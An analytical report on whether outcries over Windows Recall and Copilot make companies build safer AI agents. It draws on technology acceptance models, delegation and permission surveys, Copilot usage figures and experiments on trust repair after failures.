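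A list of scandals omits the features that nobody protested about, so it can't show whether outcries make companies improve safety. Suppose companies release 100 agentic features, and ten of them provoke an outcry. The companies later make eight of those ten safer, along with 72 of the other 90. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so the outcries made no difference, but a reader who saw only the ten would think there was strong evidence that they worked.

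The features that provoke outcries are also unusual from the start. Few products have a flaw as easy to demonstrate as the unencrypted database in the first version of Recall. A company can fix a glaring flaw quickly, so famous cases probably exaggerate how much a typical outcry would improve safety. The loudness of an outcry is also a poor guide to how many users share the complaint. When Mozilla added a button that many people had seemed to demand, 1 percent of users pressed it.

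The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because companies that make concessions before anyone complains, as Microsoft may have done after Recall, provoke no controversy and are left out of collections like this one.

Siri and Claude for Chrome provide some of the missing comparison, but they don't remove the selection bias, because both are also well known. Siri's delay publicly embarrassed Apple, and Anthropic chose to publish its attack rates. The sample still leaves out companies that quietly held back an agent for months or quietly released a weak one. A fairer sample would start from a full list of launches and then check which drew complaints and which changed.

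## What acceptance models, surveys and usage data say about adoption

Complaints about an AI feature are a poor guide to what most people will do with it, as Firefox's little-used off switch showed. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied why people adopt new software, and their models help explain when distrust changes use.

### Usefulness, ease and other people's opinions

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, argued that whether people use a program depends largely on whether they believe it will help them do their job better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). This became known as the technology acceptance model. Davis wrote six questions to measure each belief and tested them in two studies with a total of 152 users and four programs. In the first study, self-reported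 use had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. Davis also suggested that ease matters partly because people find an easy program more useful.

Another early study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), compared intentions with usage and found a correlation of 0.63 after 14 weeks. Usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions by then, while the opinions of others had no effect.

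In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared eight competing acceptance models on data from four organisations, collected at three points over six months. They combined the most successful parts into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four main factors. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy are close to Davis's usefulness and ease of use. Social influence is how far a person thinks people who matter to them want them to use the system. Facilitating conditions are practical supports such as training or a help desk.

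Venkatesh and colleagues reported that UTAUT, a model of technology acceptance, explained 69 percent of the variation in people's intentions to use a technology in the original data and 70 percent in two further organisations. But in the original data, intentions and people's sense of control together explained only 35 to 39 percent of the variation in later use. A survey in which people say they will avoid an AI agent is therefore a limited guide to whether they will use one.

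Social influence predicted people's intentions to use a system only where their organisation required it, and the effect faded with experience. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that when people are free to choose, the opinions of others work indirectly, by changing what a person believes about the technology. If the same holds for home computers, online anger at Recall would reduce its use mainly by convincing people that it was useless or unsafe, rather than by making them fear disapproval.

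### Adding trust and risk

Neither model includes trust. Leaving it out was reasonable for office word processors, but online shoppers have to give their card numbers to companies they can't see. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, gave a questionnaire to 400 students and analysed the answers of 213 who had bought books or CDs online. In predicting whether they intended to buy from the same site, usefulness had a weight of 0.40 and trust in the seller 0.26. Ease of use also had an independent effect.

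Gefen and colleagues defined trust as a belief in the seller's honesty, goodwill, ability and predictability. They left out trust in the technology because a website can be reliable but cannot have intentions. With an AI agent, users have to rely on both the software and its maker, so someone who says they don't trust Copilot may mean that it makes mistakes or that Microsoft will misuse their files.

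The students' trust depended most on believing that the site had safety mechanisms (a weight of 0.37) and on the interface looking typical (0.33). Believing that the seller had nothing to gain by cheating mattered less (0.18). A dishonest seller can copy a typical interface, so some of what raises trust has little to do with whether the seller is trustworthy.

Earlier research that Gefen and colleagues cite found that trust also increases purchases by lowering perceived risk, though their own model doesn't measure risk separately. A simplified version of all these models is a weighted sum:

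Intention = (a × usefulness) + (b × ease) + (c × social influence) + (d × trust) − (e × perceived risk)

The letters are weights that researchers estimate from surveys. Facilitating conditions are missing because in UTAUT they affect use directly, whatever the person intends.

Here is an invented example. A company adds new abilities to an agent that sorts files, and soon afterwards a researcher shows that the agent can leak those files. Perceived usefulness rises by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers usually vary), trust falls by one standard deviation, and nothing else changes. With the weights from Gefen and colleagues, the change in intention is:

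(0.40 × 0.5) + (0.26 × −1) = 0.20 − 0.26 = −0.06

People become slightly less willing to use an agent that can do more, by less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale the students used. Usefulness has more weight than trust, so willingness drops only when trust falls more than about one and a half times as far as usefulness rises.

The sum may understate the damage, since students who trusted a seller also found its site more useful. More importantly, the weights come from comparing different shoppers at one moment, all describing sellers they had already bought from. The weights therefore don't measure how much one person's intention changes after a scandal. A leaked tax return also does much more harm than an undelivered CD.

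### Features that users did not choose

The acceptance models assume that people form an intention to use something before they start using it. With an opt-out feature, use starts without that intention, and refusing takes effort. A user who mildly dislikes an AI feature may leave it on because finding the switch is more trouble than ignoring the feature. The models would therefore predict wide use of opt-out features but little enthusiasm for them, and a company's count of active devices would not distinguish willing users from reluctant ones. A count of Recall users would be better evidence of acceptance, because Recall has been opt-in since before its release.

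The closest case in UTAUT to a Copilot button that can't be removed is a workplace where the employer requires a system. But nobody has ordered a home user to use the button, even though they can't remove it. Psychologists use the term reactance for the tendency to resist what feels imposed, even something a person might have chosen freely. UTAUT's weighted sum has no term for reactance. Two people could rate Copilot as equally useful and trustworthy, and the one who found it installed without being asked might still refuse to use it.

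If reactance causes the anger, an off switch should reduce hostility even when hardly anyone uses it, because it restores the choice. Mozilla's experience is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that few Firefox users objected to AI. Microsoft similarly let people remove the Copilot app from Windows. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* explains that decision in terms close to reactance, arguing that a product users "actively resent" harms opinion of Windows more than any AI feature is worth. Removing the app restores only part of the choice, because AI remains in Start menu search, Paint, Photos and the Edge browser.

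### What people would let an agent do

General polls show that the public is worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it affects them. But these questions don't cover what people would let an AI do, and the answers change a lot when a survey names a task.

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 answers. For each task, respondents imagined an AI that could do it completely and then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

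| Answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Respondents were most keen to delegate travel and communication and least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 percent of answers were "none", meaning no AI at all. Worry about privacy doesn't explain this pattern well. Respondents were equally worried about privacy in personal finance and in mental health, yet only 18.7 percent of answers about finance were "none".

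Wheeler and colleagues found that trust predicted delegation better than any other factor they reported. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.473 points more delegation after adjustment for the other factors. The figure for privacy concern was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. People who had already used AI for a task, or who expected to save money, also wanted to delegate more.

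The privacy result is easy to misread because the analysis in effect compares people who trust the agent equally. If privacy worries reduce trust, and lower trust reduces delegation, then holding trust constant hides that effect. The trust question was also mainly about competence, because respondents reported how far they trusted the agent to complete the task. Someone could be sure that Copilot will find every tax document and still worry about what Microsoft does with them.

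Wheeler and colleagues accepted only people who had used AI, and 62 percent of the sample had a positive view of it, so the public as a whole would probably delegate less.

Respondents also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. About two-thirds of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, and nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task; many asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this wish for limited autonomy, but only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. Many people may assume they would keep that power.

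Questions about access get much more cautious answers than questions about tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners decide which permissions to give AI agents, using interviews and a survey:

- 61.7 percent of survey respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9 percent would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1 percent would never give it full administrative control of the computer.
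- 23.4 percent would never let it delete files, though 69.2 percent were less likely to allow deletion than other actions.

Most of these practitioners would keep an agent out of their email, while Wheeler's respondents wanted to hand over the whole task most often in communication, at 25.3 percent of answers. The respondents were different people, and the practitioners probably knew more about what can go wrong. But the wording probably matters too, since people may want an agent to answer their messages without having considered that it would need to read them. Microsoft's October 2026 demonstration likewise presented the task, doing one's taxes, rather than the permission behind it, which was to search the whole laptop. A company that surveys people about tasks will tend to overestimate how many would agree to the access those tasks require.

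In the practitioners' survey, 57.0 percent said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and 55.1 percent said the same about safeguards that limit risky actions. Since about as many people cited trust as cited real limits on the agent, a company has some reason to work on its image instead of the limits.

Features that record continuously may be a special case. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, designed mainly for people with memory problems, that records conversations with consent and later answers questions about them. From a survey and a pilot study, the researchers concluded that privacy limited adoption more than accuracy did. That seems to contradict Wheeler and colleagues, but a recording of a conversation also contains other people's words and material that nobody selected.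 Recall has both problems, so privacy is probably a bigger obstacle for it than for an agent that books flights.

### How many people use Recall and Copilot

There is no public figure for how many people have turned Recall on. Pippig (2026), in *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10*, reported that Windows 11 passed a billion users towards the end of 2025, and The BL:UF put the share of Windows 11 PCs able to run Recall at under 10 percent. At most about 100 million people could therefore have turned it on, and the real number is presumably far lower. Windows Central reported that Microsoft considered Recall a failure but gave no figure, so the failure may have been low use or a poor reputation.

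Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software, among 450 million commercial subscribers. Foley (2026) calculated that this was about 3.3 percent, and noted that it excluded consumer subscriptions and the many business users of the free Copilot Chat. Windows Central's *Microsoft crowns Copilot king of productivity on Windows 11* described the 3.3 percent as a share of people who interact with Copilot Chat, which suggests that most people who tried the product did not go on to pay for it. As a share of all commercial subscribers, the figure is weaker evidence that people rejected Copilot, because many of those without a paid seat may never have tried it or had an employer willing to pay for it.

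Other measures give conflicting impressions of the trend. Futurism's *Abandon Ship* (2026) cited a survey of more than 150,000 US customers by the research firm Recon Analytics. eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* used a YouGov survey of US adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days, and TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) used data on time spent with AI tools at work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the growth figures in the table's last two rows, and Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reported one of them.

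| What the figure counts | Period | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Copilot subscribers who prefer it as their main chatbot | July 2025 to January 2026 | Down from 18.8% to 11.5% | Futurism |
| US users of generative AI who prefer Copilot | February to July 2026 | Up 3 points to 8.2% | eMarketer |
| Copilot's share of AI use at work | Several years to 2026 | Flat at roughly 1% | TechRadar |
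| Copilot usage | Year to late 2025 | Nearly tripled | Windows Central |
| Copilot customers consuming credits under usage-based billing | Quarter to September 30, 2026 | Up more than 75% | Millward |

The results can all be true because they count different people and activities. Nadella's growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, since a small product can triple and remain small. The fall among paying subscribers was measured over a period that included the November 2025 outcry over the "agentic OS" post, but that period began four months before the outcry, and Google's Gemini was gaining users during it. Copilot then gained ground in the YouGov survey while Microsoft was reducing the number of Copilot buttons. The timing is not enough to conclude that the outcry caused the fall or that having fewer buttons caused the gain.

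The outside figures show that relatively few people choose Copilot over its rivals, even though Microsoft can promote it to every Windows user. Distrust and poor usefulness are both possible reasons, and the acceptance models suggest that usefulness matters more. The figures cover Copilot mainly as a chatbot and office assistant, so they can't show whether people will accept agents that work on their files.

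### Leaving Windows and switching AI off

User numbers show no mass departure from Windows 11. They grew by 45 percent in the year to late 2025, according to Pippig, who thought the end of support for Windows 10 had probably contributed. Many people may have upgraded to a system they disliked because Windows 10 would no longer get free security updates. The transition was still slower than Microsoft had expected. A total this large could also hide the gradual loss of several million people to Linux or the Mac.

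Revenue figures are also hard to interpret. Palacios (2026) reported in *Microsoft dispara sus ingresos gracias a la IA y Azure* that Windows revenue fell in the quarter to September 2026, while Microsoft's overall revenue grew 19 percent. Anger about AI may have contributed to the fall, but Windows revenue would normally drop after a wave of upgrades, because people who have just bought a PC don't need another.

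Organisations can refuse AI on behalf of thousands of people at once. The European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on work devices in 2026, and a year earlier the University of Pennsylvania's security office had urged administrators to disable Recall. Such decisions remove a group of possible buyers for paid AI services, and a security department is likely to ask for evidence before reversing one. Administrators therefore have more influence than the same number of angry home users. However, their decisions do not show what individual employees want, and may not reduce Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences.

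### Why worried people use AI anyway

People often express concern about privacy and then hand over their data, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, looked for concern in about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, written between December 2022 and July 2024. Only 1.2 percent of the posts were about security or privacy. The share of users who worry could be much higher, since worried users may post only about other topics. People who refuse to use ChatGPT also have little reason to join the forum.

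Ali and colleagues found that, among the people who did discuss privacy, some limited what they shared and changed their settings, some asked how the company used their data, and some dismissed the risk because the tool was convenient. Others felt they would lose control of their data whatever they did. Concern also rose and fell with the news. For example, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI led to more worry about sharing data with third parties.

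Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap between people's stated worries and their behavior. One view is that behavior shows people's real priorities, because they can complain in a survey without giving anything up. In a milder version, called the privacy calculus, people weigh benefits against risks, so someone can care about privacy and still decide that a service is worth the risk. On this view, a company may reasonably take continued use as a sign of acceptance.

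The opposing view is that continued use often reflects ignorance or resignation. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that people who told chatbots sensitive things misunderstood what happened to the information and accepted disclosure in exchange for a useful service. Jawaid and colleagues cite similar findings on smart speaker owners, whose worries didn't match what the devices did. They often responded by muting a speaker or moving it to another room. If people don't know what a company collects, or believe they can't prevent it, their use is weak evidence of consent.

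People can worry about AI in general and still let an agent book a flight, just as someone who distrusts banks can still have an account, so there may also be less of a paradox than it seems. In the delegation survey, people's general attitude to AI did not predict how much of a task they would delegate once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust in the agent and other details of the task. This supports the idea that surveys on AI in general measure something different from people's decisions about particular features.

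This last explanation best fits deliberate choices, such as asking an agent to plan a trip. Resignation is more plausible for preinstalled AI, because the user never made a decision that could reveal a preference. Asking people clearly whether they want a feature, and letting them refuse with one click, would separate the explanations. Firefox's switch is an imperfect test because users have to find the settings page first. Recall's set-up screen would be a better test, though its wording encourages people to say yes. Microsoft presumably knows how many people accept but has not published the figure.

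### Do the critics represent other users?

People who complain online are not a random sample of users. The Stack counted more than 400 replies to the "agentic OS" post, while the operating system has about a billion users. Many of the most prominent critics were developers or security specialists, who know more about software than most people and have different needs.

Critics who want no AI in Windows at all are probably a minority. Even for mental health, where people in the delegation survey refused AI most often, they accepted at least a little help in about two-thirds of their answers. The critics' demand for a real choice has much wider support, judging by Pew's finding that a majority of Americans want more control and by the practitioners' reluctance to give an agent access to their email. A company will therefore misjudge its customers if it reads the replies as a rejection of all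 AI or dismisses them as the complaints of a few enthusiasts.

Companies also need to judge some complaints on their technical merits, regardless of how many people make them. In 2024 a handful of researchers were right that Recall's database was unencrypted, a flaw that no survey of ordinary users could have found. Popular accusations can be false. In August 2026 some users accused Windows 11 of spying on them through a new background process. TechRadar's *Is Windows 11 spying on you via a new background process?* found that it was not, but concluded that Microsoft had to do better on privacy.

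### Do companies lose enough to change?

Microsoft's losses among existing Windows users appear too small, or at least too hard to detect, to force a change. Switching operating systems means replacing programs and learning new habits, and employees usually can't switch, so an unhappy user is more likely to stay and ignore the AI.

Microsoft could lose more from Copilot subscriptions it hasn't yet sold than from those it has. Each additional 1% of its 450 million commercial subscribers who took up Copilot would add 4.5 million seats, almost a third of the number it had in January 2026. Windows Central cited a report that Microsoft's sales staff were struggling to meet their goals, mainly because of weak demand, though Microsoft dismissed the concerns.

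Trust seems to affect whether people would pay for an agent. In the delegation survey, each extra point of trust in an agent multiplied the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by about 1.5. Among those who would pay something, trust made no clear difference to the amount. The median offer was only $5 a month, and in 30.5 percent of answers people would pay nothing. These payments were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay.

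Microsoft therefore has a financial reason to win trust, mostly from businesses and other buyers who are undecided about paying. Usefulness also affects whether they pay, so making Copilot work well may bring a better return than making it safer. Microsoft has much less to gain from winning the trust of home users who would never subscribe, and it loses little if they leave the feature on but never use it.

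## What experiments on trust repair predict

To win over businesses that are undecided about Copilot, Microsoft would need to know what restores trust after a failure. Psychologists have studied this mainly by staging a small betrayal in a laboratory and varying what the offender says or does next. They use the term "trust repair" for any effort to restore trust, including apologies, explanations, promises and changes in conduct. The results conflict in places, but they support a few predictions about how people would react to Microsoft.

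### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of this research uses Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 account of trust, in which people decide whether to trust someone by judging three qualities. Ability is whether the person can do what is needed. Benevolence is whether they care about the interests of the person trusting them. Integrity is whether they keep to principles that person accepts, such as honesty. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) applies the same three qualities to organisations.

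Suppose an agent emails a family's bank statements to the wrong relative. If the agent misread the address, people will doubt its ability. If the maker had switched the agent on without asking, to get more users, people will doubt the maker's benevolence. If the maker had lied that the agent couldn't send bank statements, people will doubt the maker's integrity.

Experiments usually compare only two kinds of failure: competence violations, which people attribute to lack of skill, and integrity violations, which they attribute to dishonesty or disregard for others. The same event can be either, depending on which explanation people accept. Someone could see Recall's unencrypted database as a mistake by hurried engineers or as proof that Microsoft didn't care. Having Recall on by default is harder to explain as a mistake, because somebody has to choose a default.

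The distinction matters because people weigh a single act differently when judging skill than when judging honesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that one success is good evidence of skill, since an unskilled person couldn't have managed it, while one failure proves little because skilled people sometimes fail too. One honest act proves little about honesty, because dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them, but most people assume that only a dishonest person would embezzle.

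### Apology against denial

To test this implication, Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a video of a candidate's interview. The recruiter mentioned a report that the candidate had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

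| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Poor knowledge | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The faulty tax return was the same in every version. Apologising helped the candidate when she was accused of ignorance and hurt her when she was accused of dishonesty. The choice between apology and denial mostly affected how honest she seemed to the students and made little difference to how competent they thought she was.

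Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 students, the accusation of deliberate misconduct cut the candidate's integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. After a denial, the rating was 4.39 in the main experiment, although the two studies had different participants.

Denying an accusation of bad faith may backfire on a company if evidence later shows that the accusation was true. Kim and colleagues ran the experiment again with 444 students and added an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. When she was guilty of deliberate misconduct, the students rated her integrity about the same whether she had apologised (2.63) or falsely denied it (2.72). Kim and colleagues concluded that a false denial does almost no harm on most of their measures, but the students were much less willing to hire her after a false denial (2.82) than after an apology (4.07). Researchers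 can take a software product apart and publish what they find, so this second experiment is probably the better guide for a company like Microsoft.

In two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007, *Silence Speaks Volumes*) found that refusing to comment was a poor response to both kinds of violation. Like an apology, silence doesn't answer the question of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the offender will do better.

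### Promises, conduct and deception

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) put participants' money at stake, whereas the students in Kim's experiments had lost nothing themselves. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds. In each round, they received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. A participant who expected a fair share would pass, so passing is a behavioural measure of trust. It also matched how much participants said they trusted their partner.

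The researchers invented the partner and fixed its choices in advance. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. The partner also lied to half of the participants before the first two rounds, offering to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

The table shows how many percentage points each message added to or subtracted from the share of people who passed their money. The figures come from a model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the choices, and each row describes people who received only that kind of message.

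| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Estimated long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

A promise had a large immediate effect, but by round 6 it no longer made a clear difference, because people who had received no promise had also seen the partner behave well. The apology had no detectable effect in any round. The lies did lasting damage to trust, even though the partner's later conduct was the same for everyone. They also made later promises much less effective. In round 3, a promise raised passing by only about 7 points among people who had been lied to, compared with 58 among those who had not.

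Schweitzer and colleagues write that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". This claim is too strong, because their experiment had only five rounds of good behaviour and the long-term figure is an extrapolation. However, the gap was growing when the experiment ended.

Schweitzer and colleagues' finding on apologies seems to contradict Kim's, but Kim's apology included a promise that the mistake would not happen again. Schweitzer and colleagues tested the two separately and found that it was the promise that helped rebuild trust. Their apology also offered no explanation or compensation, and their participants had just lost money, which may have made them harder to placate than Kim's participants, who were judging a stranger on video.

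Trust was easier to recover in the game than it would be for a software company, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. By contrast, a user who has removed Recall from Windows sees none of Microsoft's later good conduct.

### What a company has to do beyond the statement

Gillespie and Dietz doubt that experiments on two people carry over to organisations. In a laboratory, one person does wrong and sends one message. In a company, blame is spread across many people, the failure is usually public, and employees often know more than the official account admits. Gillespie and Dietz therefore propose a process in four stages:

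1. The company quickly acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops any harm that is still going on.
2. It works out what went wrong across the whole organisation and publishes the result.
3. It apologises and compensates people where it was at fault, and reforms whatever caused the failure.
4. It checks whether the reforms worked and acts on what it finds.

They also distinguish two ways of restoring trust. A company can show good qualities, for example by apologising or treating people generously, or it can limit itself so that it can't easily repeat the failure. They expect limits to matter more after an integrity violation, because people discount good deeds by someone they consider dishonest. Voluntary limits should also count for more than those a regulator imposes. The company's signals have to be consistent, because people who feel betrayed look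 for signs that nothing has changed.

This theory is about employees, and Gillespie and Dietz did not test it. Its advice to admit fault also conflicts with some experiments. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli and colleagues (2017) found that denial repaired trust in an organisation more than apology did, even when there was strong evidence of guilt. Gillespie and Dietz had rejected denial because an organisation that has failed, as they define failure, is at least partly responsible, and because insiders can expose a lie. The disagreement may be partly about time, since a false denial can raise trust when people first read it and still be a bad policy once an employee or a researcher contradicts it.

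### When a machine breaks trust

Trust repair experiments have produced less consistent results with machines than with people. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, then at the University of Michigan. The review found no consistent pattern in how people respond when a robot tries to repair trust, and little theory to explain the differences.

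Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at repair with no attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". An average can hide cases where repair works well, but this result is a reason not to expect much from an AI assistant's apology.

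In another experiment by the same two researchers, people worked with a robot that failed them several times and tried to repair trust after each failure. No strategy fully restored trust, and denials did worst. Robert told the University of Michigan's news service that the results supported the saying "three strikes and you're out". Yet *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial, justification and a promise to do better all worked for a robot in a game. The tasks and measures differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

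People's existing attitudes may partly explain the inconsistency. In an experiment with 100 people, summarised on the research portal CPS-VO, participants' prior attitudes affected how well trust repairs worked, and the effect was largest for promises. If this applies to Windows, a promise from Microsoft would work best on people who already liked its products, which many of the critics in November 2025 did not.

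*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) is more relevant to the dispute about defaults. People recovered their belief in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity when it explained a failure as an error, but only their belief in its ability when it explained the failure as a choice. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

Compensation may repair trust better than any explanation. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people did an online task with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust. Compensation was the most effective repair and made them more willing to work with the robot again. It is less clear what compensation would mean for Recall, since most of its critics had lost nothing.

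None of these experiments involved an agent with access to the participants' own files. When a robot fetches the wrong box, the participant loses a point in a game and can see the mistake, but a user may see no sign that an agent has copied a folder to the wrong place.

### Why repaired trust may be undeserved

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* defines trust repair as an act by a system, after a violation, that is meant to increase a person's trust. A system can meet this definition without working any better. Most of the experiments likewise measure how much people trust the offender, not whether that trust is warranted. In Schweitzer's game, the promise raised passing by 58 points before the partner had returned any money, so participants would have reacted the same way to a partner who intended to break the promise.

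Features unrelated to reliability can have a similar effect. In the 2025 study of robot voices, people's behaviour showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the game's default voice, although they reported the opposite in questionnaires. Trust gained this way is dangerous when an agent can send messages or delete files, because people are likely to check an agent less when they trust it more.

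#### More control, more disclosure

People may respond to the feeling of control more than to the protection it gives them. Settings that give users control may therefore be a less safe way to win trust than they seem, even though they change what the product can do. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) found in three experiments that people with more control over the publication of their personal information revealed more of it, including sensitive details. In one experiment, the researchers told some students that their profile would certainly be published and others that there was only a 50 percent chance. The second group was less willing to answer intrusive questions, even though fewer strangers would probably see their answers. Losing control over publication to chance bothered them more than the actual exposure.

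Giving people more control can therefore leave them worse off if they share so much more that the added risk outweighs the protection. If an agent asks before opening the Documents folder, a user might keep more private files there or give the agent tasks they would otherwise have done themselves.

An October 2026 study shows how this might work with AI memory. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with a filter called FENCE. Users choose from 15 categories of information, such as health or family matters, and FENCE keeps any conversation that touches on them out of the chatbot's long-term memory. Fifteen people tried both this chatbot and an ordinary version, in which they had to find and delete memories afterwards.

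The median trust rating rose from 3 to 4 with FENCE. Ten of the 15 participants trusted it more than the ordinary version, two trusted it less, and three rated both the same. Participants also found FENCE easier to use and better understood what the system remembered and why. In the ordinary version, only three found the memory management page on their own, and seven asked the chatbot to forget, which may do nothing. FENCE's control improves on this because it works automatically.

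It is less clear that the extra trust matched the extra protection. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the AI model that FENCE uses to recognise sensitive material found about 82 percent of it. FENCE also sends conversations to Google's Gemini to generate replies, so protected information still leaves the user's computer. Xu and colleagues state that they did not address what an AI provider does with the data, including training, staff access and breaches. Participants still said they felt much safer and more comfortable about sharing. Their answers were not mistaken, because they were rating only how the system managed its memory, but a person who feels safer may forget that limit.

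Some participants were more careful. One planned to start a new conversation, ask the chatbot about something it was supposed to have forgotten, and compare the answer with what it remembered from an ordinary chat. Few users of a commercial product would go to that trouble. The study was also small and short, and none of the participants had experienced a failure beforehand, so it shows how control affects trust in a new product, not how a company can regain trust.

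#### Why people stop reading prompts

Permission prompts are the most common form of control over agents, and they work only if people read them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that just 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app. In its online survey, only 3 percent could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

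Repetition makes people more likely to ignore prompts. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning changed its appearance. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of attention, but the result suggests that carelessness isn't the only reason people ignore prompts, because the brain does less work on an image it has already seen.

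An agent can ask for permission many times an hour, far more often than a phone asks about a new app. If a company responds to public distrust by adding prompts, it could truthfully say that users have more control, yet users might approve every request without reading it. Asking only before actions that are risky or hard to undo would make this less likely.

### What laboratory experiments leave out

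Schweitzer's participants took part for about an hour and a half and could earn a few dollars, while the argument over Windows Recall has lasted more than two years and concerns years of private records. The higher stakes could make people less forgiving, but they could also make people pay closer attention to what Microsoft changes, which would help the company if it makes real improvements.

The experiments also mostly involve strangers, whereas Windows users have known Microsoft for years, and many had a settled opinion of it before Recall. Schweitzer and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that a betrayal does more damage in an established relationship. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which denial worked better after a long series of interactions than after a short one. Microsoft's history with its users could therefore either help or hurt it.

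Kim's design is closer to the Windows case in that the students had suffered no harm and were judging an accusation they had heard from someone else, much like a person who reads about Recall in the news. Kim's experiments are therefore a better guide to public opinion, while Schweitzer's are a better guide to how people react when an agent has lost their files.

### Five predictions checked against Windows

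The Windows record consists mainly of announcements, press reports and complaints rather than repeated measurements of the same people's trust, so it can show whether events fit a prediction but not how large an effect was.

**Repair should work less well when the failure looks deliberate.** This follows from Kim's experiments and from the 2025 comparison of errors and choices. In 2024 Microsoft changed both Recall's unencrypted database, which could pass for an error, and its default setting, which looked deliberate. By 2026 even Hagenah praised the encryption, so Microsoft had recovered some of its reputation for ability. Doubts about its intentions lasted longer. Signal and Brave blocked Recall after the redesign, and the first reactions to Context Vault were rather negative. This matches the prediction, although no repair would win over people who don't want an AI memory from any company.

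**A denial should help only until evidence contradicts it.** Microsoft's denial in April 2026 that Hagenah had found a vulnerability tests this only partly, because Kim's second experiment included an official ruling on guilt and nobody has settled the dispute between Microsoft and Hagenah. Commentators took different sides. The denial would become riskier if criminals began using Hagenah's method, because the public would then be considering victims as well as a technical argument.

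**A promise should help at first, but people then judge by conduct.** Davuluri made such a promise in a March 2026 letter, and Microsoft kept much of it. The record doesn't show how much the letter raised trust, so the initial benefit is untested. The evidence fits the prediction about conduct better. Renaming Notepad's AI tools instead of removing them gave sceptics a reason to doubt the rest, and in October an executive's remark about AI overshadowed the news of further cutbacks. This is consistent with Gillespie and Dietz's theory, which predicts that one contradictory signal can outweigh several reassuring ones.

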